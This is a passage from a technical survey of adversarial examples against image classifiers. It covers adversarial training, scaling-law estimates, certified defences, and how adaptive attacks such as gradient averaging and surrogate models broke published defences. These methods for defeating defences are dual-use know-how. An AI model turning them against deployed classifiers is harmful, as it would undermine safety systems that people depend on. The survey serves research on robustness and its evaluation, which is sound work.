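The experiments show that people withstand transferred attacks far better than ordinary networks do, as in Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison of 52% with 85.3%, but not how people would fare against an attack designed for them. Each person may also have weaknesses that an average over many viewers would hide.

Guo and colleagues suggest repeating their procedure with people's behaviour instead of neurons. Researchers would fit a model to people's answers, attack it, show people the resulting images and refit the model to their new answers. *MAME* describes a related search for metamers that uses feedback from human viewers.

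### Possible sources of human robustness

Researchers can copy a feature of human vision into a network and then attack the network with full knowledge of its design. This is a more direct test of whether the feature provides robustness than any experiment on people.

Babies see blurred, low-contrast pictures with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that improved in the same order, simulating vision from birth to age 25. At the highest attack strength they tested, accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%. The gradual improvement in contrast mattered most.

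The method changes only the training pictures, so PGD can compute gradients through the finished network as usual. This makes the result better evidence than most in this area. But the attack may have been weak, since the ordinary network kept 11% accuracy, while PGD at 8/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0% in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues also report that adversarial training did well against gradient attacks, while their own method was better against several kinds of noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time. AutoAttack at a standard perturbation budget would be a stronger test.

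People look at a scene through a series of glances, each sharp only at the centre. Mukherjee and colleagues tested GFNet, a network that first views a shrunken copy of the picture and then several close-up crops. On PGD examples made on a ResNet-34 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, GFNet was 57.8% accurate, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the attack did not account for the glances, and part of the benefit came from training at low resolution. An adaptive attacker would compute gradients through all the crops. Zhao and colleagues' attack on commercial models already averages its gradient over random crops.

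The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, but a very brief glimpse leaves little time to use the feedback. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that this might explain why their pictures fooled people who saw them briefly but generally not people who had longer to look. They also noted that people with more time might be just as vulnerable to other attacks, and that feedback might only stop attacks from transferring from networks that lack it. Veerabadran and colleagues later found that a small bias remained even with unlimited viewing time, which slightly weakens the case for feedback as the explanation.

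Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback or sideways connections made networks more robust. Such gains are hard to verify because a network with feedback may process a picture many times before classifying it, and an attack that omits some of those rounds will compute a misleading gradient.

**Early visual processing and noise.** Feather and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, with fixed filters and with noise during training. It was more robust than the ordinary version and as robust as one that blurred its activations before shrinking them, a standard engineering fix. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on imitating the brain. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise patterned like the variability of neurons. In its default tests, the researchers shaped the noise using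 the same type and strength of attack they later tested, which gives the defender advance knowledge of the attack.

A person who is unsure about an object can walk round it. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to combine what it has seen and move its camera to views that should reduce its uncertainty. They report that this cut the success rate of adversarial patches by 95% across tasks that included face recognition and driving, and that it also protected against adaptive attacks.

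Of these proposals, movement has the clearest reason to work against an informed attacker, because one printed patch must mislead the agent from every viewpoint it may choose. But the agent also trained on patches from a range of attacks, so some of its robustness may come from a form of adversarial training. The protection also depends on the attacker having to place a fixed object in the scene, since someone who could alter each camera frame separately could design a new perturbation for every view.

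## Defences by training and defences with a proof

The most successful defence trains a network on attacks against itself, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will resist a better attack. Other methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer for a given picture, but they usually cover smaller changes or leave the network less accurate.

### One step of adversarial training

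Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ (theta) stands for all the weights. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. On CIFAR-10, one training step works like this:

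1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Run seven steps of PGD against the current network, each changing every value by 2/255, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The weights have now changed, so the next batch needs new attacks.

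The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the slope of the highest loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because ReLU has a sharp corner and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

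Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the gradient for the input another, and the gradient for the weights a third, an ordinary training step takes three units. Each attack step needs a forward pass and the gradient for the input, so with seven of them the training step takes 17 units, nearly six times as many. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at nine times for the ten-step attacks now common on CIFAR-10.

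Training with an attack that needs less computation than PGD can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step gradient sign attack at 8/255, it fitted the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Some small networks trained with PGD gave the same class for every picture, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

Adversarial training removes most of the weaknesses that a network shares with ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 86.0% accurate on PGD examples made using an ordinarily trained copy, almost as accurate as on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on examples made using a second adversarially trained copy, and to 50.0% on examples of the same strength made using the network itself.

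### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench lists a network from Mądry and colleagues' paper with 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows some of the later steps, with the lowest robust accuracy that any recorded attack has produced:

| Year | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on PGD examples | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
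| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which still holds the record in late 2026. Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* in July that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, gives 74% as the best measured result. Bunzel's tables list another network first, with 75.3% under AutoAttack. That network adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, and an adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 73.1%. RobustBench records adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack because new defences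 may become tuned to the standard test.

On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's tables is 62.1% at 4/255, with 78.8% clean accuracy. The result comes from the same extra operation, but it is probably close to accurate, since Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images for a network of the same design without that operation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure, not included in the ranking, of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters trained on a dataset of a billion images.

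### What produced the gains

The TRADES loss, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

L(x, y) + β × max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how far the second list departs from the first. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures, while the second rewards giving the same answer under attack, with its weight set by β. If a network with two classes gives the right one a probability of 90% on the clean picture and 60% under attack, the first term is 0.11. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second is 1.13, so training mostly targets stability under attack.

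Compared with Mądry and colleagues' entry, which used the same network design, TRADES raised robust accuracy by 9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2. The new loss may not account for all of that gain, because it also matters when training stops. In ordinary training, accuracy on new pictures usually levels off once the network fits its training set. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new pictures often peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that plain adversarial training, stopped near the peak, could match most of the improvements reported for newer losses. RobustBench lists their network at 53.4% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES, though their network is also wider.

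More data delays the decline, and the ranking includes some fairly well-controlled comparisons of how much it helps. In one 2020 paper, adding photographs to the training data for the same large network design raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%.

Training that design on generated pictures also helps. It reached 66.1% with 100 million of them in a 2021 paper, and two years later another team reached 70.7% with only 50 million pictures from better diffusion models. RobustBench does not count generated pictures as extra data because the generators learned from CIFAR-10, so the pictures add variety but no new photographs. The gain from real photographs is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem about needing more examples, but the gain from generated ones suggests that adversarial training had been making poor use of the original 50,000.

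Robust accuracy also rises with network size. Among three networks trained on the 2021 paper's 100 million generated pictures, it was 58.5% for the smallest, 63.4% for the middle one and 66.1% for the largest.

### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far larger networks and more and better training data could improve robustness. They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures, using each picture once, with few exceptions. They varied picture quality by using seven settings of the image generators, and measured it by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match. The FID of their generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65.

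Their main formula for the loss is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many pictures. B and E both depend on the quality of the pictures. The researchers fitted the formula to some of their generators, and it then predicted the loss on two others that they had held back.

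Training took about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with the usual 6 × N × D for language models. The multiplier is much larger here because of the attack steps and because a convolutional network uses each weight at many places in the image.

The best split between network size and data is the one that minimises the loss for a fixed amount of computation. With good pictures, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times as much computation needs a network about 9 times as large and 11 times as many pictures. If the pictures are poor, more of the computation should go into size. By this standard, the previous record holder had too many parameters and too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third as large, and it scored about one point higher.

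The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their own record took a little over 10²¹ FLOPs, about a billionth as much.

The ceiling is uncertain because the estimate of 10³⁰ extends a curve over nine powers of ten and assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. The ceiling also depends on the type of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no E and so no floor. For one set of pictures, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, while the formulas with a floor put the minimum loss at about 0.55. Nobody has trained a network large enough to tell which is right.

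### Attacks that change what people see

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the altered pictures and rated their confidence. The people then classified the originals.

The people correctly identified about 64% of the altered pictures, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

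The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters made the same mistake, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The rest showed no clear object.

The budget of 8/255 was supposed to be small enough to preserve the true label. Whether it does hardly matters for ordinary networks, since faint patterns that mean nothing to people are enough to fool these networks. A robust network ignores most of those patterns, and the changes that still fool it are more often ones that people respond to. Gaziv and colleagues found the same in larger photographs, with a much larger budget.

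However, invalid pictures explain only part of the network's failures, since about 72% of the pictures it got wrong were still valid. Removing the invalid ones raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which leaves the network 17 points behind.

The human results are rough because all three people tested belonged to the research team and the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. The attack was also aimed at the network rather than at people. AutoAttack would have produced different pictures for a different network, so the close match between the predicted ceiling and the human accuracy of 90.5% may be partly luck.

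Still, the study affects how to interpret the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy, because mislabelled attacks would keep robust accuracy below 100% even if the two did not otherwise conflict. A network that got every valid picture right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training tend to compare a new robust network only with earlier robust ones, which hides how much clean accuracy it has lost. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The third column uses only models for which the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same design was available:

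| Pictures and budget | Robust models | Average loss, same design | Average loss, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples.

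Comparing adversarially trained models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary model may have a better design. Comparing models of the same design probably understates the effect, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data and some of the ordinary ImageNet models used training recipes that have since improved.

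The top-ranked robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures than earlier ones did. As researchers added data, clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose together, which fits the view that the two conflict less when data are plentiful. But Bartoldson and colleagues' network still gets 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, about twelve times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network. Someone who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the extra errors.

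### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Moving just three values of a small picture from 0 to 1 produces almost the same L2 change as moving all 3,072 by 8/255, but it exceeds the L-infinity limit many times over, so training includes nothing like it. Larger changes of the same kind can also reduce accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit.

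Training against attacks under one norm helps somewhat against attacks under others. The billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* trained only on L-infinity attacks, yet it beat earlier models trained the same way by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 points under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes. But a defender has to withstand whichever attack works best. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the RobustBench ranking with attacks under all three norms and argues that such tests reveal worst-case failures that would otherwise be missed.

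### A proof from random noise

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. No later attack can lower it. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and occasionally these two are nearly equal. A small network from 2020 listed on RobustBench has 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.2% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.7%.

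Randomised smoothing provides the certificate that scales best to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a picture x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common class.

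If f gives class A for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, then g returns A for every picture within an L2 distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve, as in the earlier formulas about noise, and Φ does the reverse. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix a change δ, and assume nothing about f except that it answers A on a share p of the noisy copies of x.
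2. Among all classifiers for which this is true, find the one that answers A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. It should spend its A answers on points that are common around x but rare around x + δ. The two clouds of noise are round and equally wide, so only a point's position along the direction of δ matters. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
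3. Moving from x to x + δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of A answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This share stays above one half, and A keeps winning the vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the radius grows slowly with the share:

| Share of noisy copies classified as A | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
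| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

If 99% of the noisy copies vote for an answer, for example, a change of length 1 can't reduce that share below 63%, so the answer doesn't change. The proof works for any f, however large or fragile. The classifier f may well have adversarial examples much closer to x, but they are too rare among the noisy copies to change the outcome of the vote.

### The price of smoothing

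Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one picture on a single graphics card took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and with 100 it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

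Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the most that one can conclude at this level of confidence is that p exceeds about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise, and more noise makes pictures harder to recognise. The classifier f trains on noisy pictures for this reason, but its accuracy still drops. These were Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius:

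| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the L-infinity budgets that most attacks use. A change of 4/255 to every value of a full-size ImageNet picture has an L2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, covering every change of up to 8/255 per value requires an L2 radius of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, f would have to give the same class for more than 99.97% of the noisy copies.

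Newer versions of smoothing do better. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 and 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it reports 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 and 72.3% clean accuracy. Both certified figures were the highest in its comparisons, but they may not be the highest overall. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that use diffusion models still lead on ImageNet, although they run 9 to 12 times slower than its own method.

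### Following bounds through a network

Bound propagation gives a certificate without random sampling. It starts with the range each input value can take within the budget, then calculates a range for every number in the first layer, then the next, up to the class scores. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests CROWN-IBP, a common method of this kind, and counts a picture as certified only if the right class provably scores higher than every other class throughout the permitted range.

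The ranges are safe but often too wide. Take two inputs, both 0.5, with a budget of 0.1, and an invented network that computes

a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂,
lead = b − 2 × max(0, a) − 0.5.

Each input can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and b between 0.8 and 1.2. Taking the lowest b and the highest a gives a lead of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method does not certify the point. But these two extremes cannot occur together, because b is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, and a is highest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4. The true minimum of the lead is 0.1, so the network is robust at this point.

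Giving each activation in a network a simple range allows combinations of values that cannot occur together, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid these errors by tracking which combinations are possible, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. The usual remedy is to train the network so that the simple ranges stay narrow, which restricts what it can learn. One such method left many of a network's filters at exactly zero. Smoothing a network of the same small design gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

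Scale remains a weakness of these methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer convolutional network, following recent work in the area, and tests it on images no larger than the small ones in Tiny-ImageNet.

A third family of methods builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. A change of L2 length r can then reduce the lead of the top class by at most √2 × r, so a lead of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.35. Computing this radius takes one ordinary pass through the network. Other versions use the L-infinity norm. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that Lipschitz-based methods outperform certified training of ordinary ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

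Generated images help here, as they do in adversarial training. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that they raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points. It also cites measurements by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points. Since each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again, the amount needed soon becomes impractical.

### Word substitutions

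Bound propagation also works on text if the attacker may only replace words with listed alternatives. For each position, the method finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words, then passes these boxes through the network to get a range for each output. A review with 40 replaceable words and 8 options for each has about 10³⁶ versions, and one calculation covers them all, which avoids the NP-hard search for the worst version. However, each box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, so the output ranges are wider than necessary.

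In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers in this way. The best had certificates for about three quarters of film reviews. The proof covers only substitutions from a fixed list of alternative words, so it doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list, misspellings, added words or rewritten sentences. If the list contains a word that changes the meaning, the classifier has to ignore a real difference.

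### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. A classifier can have a large certified radius around a picture it misclassifies, so certified accuracy counts only correct answers. A certificate for one picture also provides no guarantee for the next.

The guarantee from smoothing applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise. In practice, a program takes a limited number of samples and declines to answer when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can make the program decline often by pushing the vote close to even. Frequent failures to answer may be harmless in software that sorts photos, but not in software that drives a car.

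The most important limitation is that the norm doesn't match human perception. Raising every value in a small colour picture by 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255, makes it slightly brighter. The L2 length of this change is 2.8, more than twice the radius of 1.16 in the example above. Shifting the picture by one pixel can be an even larger change by this measure. A certificate covers neither change, although neither would make a person doubt the label. It also doesn't cover a printed patch, a new camera angle or different lighting. Researchers can prove robustness to some of these changes separately, but only after describing each one mathematically.

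The norm can also allow changes that alter what people see in a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid pictures all lie within 8/255 of a test picture, but in many of them people saw the wrong object or none at all. A classifier with perfect certified accuracy at that radius would have to give every one of them its original label, so it would disagree with most people about what those pictures show.

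## The record of defences under new attacks

Most defences looked strong in their inventors' tests but failed when someone else designed an adaptive attack against them. Adversarial training and certificates have held up.

### Three re-examinations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. The methods came from the first seven papers on detection, so the selection did not favour weak ones. An attacker who knew which method was in use could evade any of the ten. One method gave the network an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks made on an unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than those needed to fool the unprotected network.

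The best detector ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and rejected a picture if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then searched for changes that fooled many of the random versions at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this took changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them.

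Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without a formal proof, to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it, performed as well as their inventors had claimed.

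By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences, using only known techniques (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Most proved no more robust than an undefended network, though a few kept some robustness. One classifier built from adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37% accuracy under attack, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

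Of the 32 defences, 30 did worse than claimed, and both exceptions used adversarial training. If the 30 failures were a random sample of other defences, a survival rate above about 10% would be unlikely. The sample is not quite random, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas, and researchers may be less likely to publish attacks that fail. The record is still a good reason to doubt a new defence until someone has attacked it properly. It does not prove that a robust classifier is impossible, since a new design could still succeed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of proposals and breaks, and concludes that no current defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

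### Gradient masking

A defence masks the gradient if it leaves the errors in place but makes the slope useless for finding them. Take an invented classifier with one input, x, whose right class leads by

lead = 0.5 − 8(x − 0.5).

At x = 0.5, the lead is 0.5 and the slope is −8, so an attacker raises x to reduce the lead. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker reaches x = 0.6, where the lead is −0.3 and the classifier is wrong.

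Now suppose the defender rounds the lead to the nearest 0.01. Its graph becomes a staircase with zero slope on each step, so PGD does not move. The classifier seems robust, but the lead at 0.6 is still −0.3. An attacker can recover the slope by comparing two points. The rounded lead is 0.50 at x = 0.50 and 0.42 at x = 0.51, so the slope is −0.08/0.01, or −8.

A nonzero slope can also mislead the attacker. If the defender adds a ripple of 0.02 × sin(1000(x − 0.5)) to the original lead, the lead changes by at most 0.02 anywhere, but the slope at 0.5 changes from −8 to +12, so the attacker's first step goes the wrong way. Averaging the slope over many nearby points cancels most of the ripple and gives a value close to −8.

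Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of averaging against a defence designed to make gradients useless. Each layer kept only the largest tenth of its activations and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input made the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10. Averaging over 20,000 random changes at each step cut that to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, and it probably failed here because the attack used in training could not find the network's real weaknesses either.

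Athalye and colleagues describe three sources of masking and a remedy for each:

- **Steps without a useful slope**, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the step as usual but computes the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged, or replaces it with a smooth approximation.
- **Random steps**, which give a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One team had called an attack on all of its random resizings "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.
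- **Long loops run on each picture**, through which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the loop.

Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found a high degree of it in fully differentiable networks.

Some test results reveal gradient masking. A one-step attack may beat PGD, an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them, or a larger allowed change may cause no more errors. The simplest check is to remove the limit on the change. An attacker can then replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under such an attack and attributes this to masking.

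### Ideas behind the failed defences

Many defences are based on an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, so their failures are evidence about the cause, though weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Thermometer encoding, a defence meant to break that linearity, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its reported accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures was 50% without adversarial training and 80% with it. New attacks by Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The failure does not refute the linear explanation, because the encoding may have masked the gradient without making the network less linear.

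Other researchers assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of realistic pictures, and tried to move each picture back onto it before classifying it. The accuracy under attack of one such defence, PixelDefend, fell from 46% to 9%. Another, Defense-GAN, redrew handwritten digits with an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real version redrew digits imperfectly, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. Adversarial examples therefore need not lie off the manifold, which is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold attacks.

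The detectors relied on a related assumption, that adversarial examples differ measurably from natural pictures. One measured how closely a picture's activations in the last hidden layer resembled those of training pictures from the same class. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time. They concluded that no known property separates the two kinds.

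### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed to match years of adversarial training without using any. It has three parts:

1. The network receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all enlarged to the same size. Each copy has random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.
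2. Separate classifiers read the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer see a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still represent a dog.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores. It first rescales them so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a middle or third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

The last step limits the effect of one badly fooled layer. If the score for "dog" minus the score for "car" is 2, 2 and −10 in three layers, the average favours "car" but the median favours "dog".

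Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, and the CIFAR-10 result would have beaten the record on the *RobustBench* ranking. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as the target class. They proposed that networks with this property are generally robust.

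Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the network's last layer to guarantee that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, much as the planted prompts for GPT-2 guaranteed a solution. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss and saw sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the random noise constant.

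Their own attack computed changes on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then applied them to the real one. CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The table shows accuracy on 100 test pictures as they strengthened the attack:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
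| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Recognisable changes therefore don't guarantee robustness. AutoAttack also gave a poor estimate of the robustness of this defence, which behaves randomly. AutoAttack is much more reliable on adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that using 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robust accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by less than 1%.

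The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report put the ensemble's robust accuracy near zero because of a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the budget to the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack and describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025). Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

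Fort also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the ensemble and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is only an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Zhang and colleagues had used the public code, which gives somewhat lower accuracy than the original paper reported, so the robustness of the strongest version remains uncertain. Fort adds that some successful attacks also changed what people saw. At a lecture, he showed altered pictures of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose "road" and "mountain", the same labels the network had given. Two pictures are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found many such cases with their adversarially trained network.

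### Agents that attack defences

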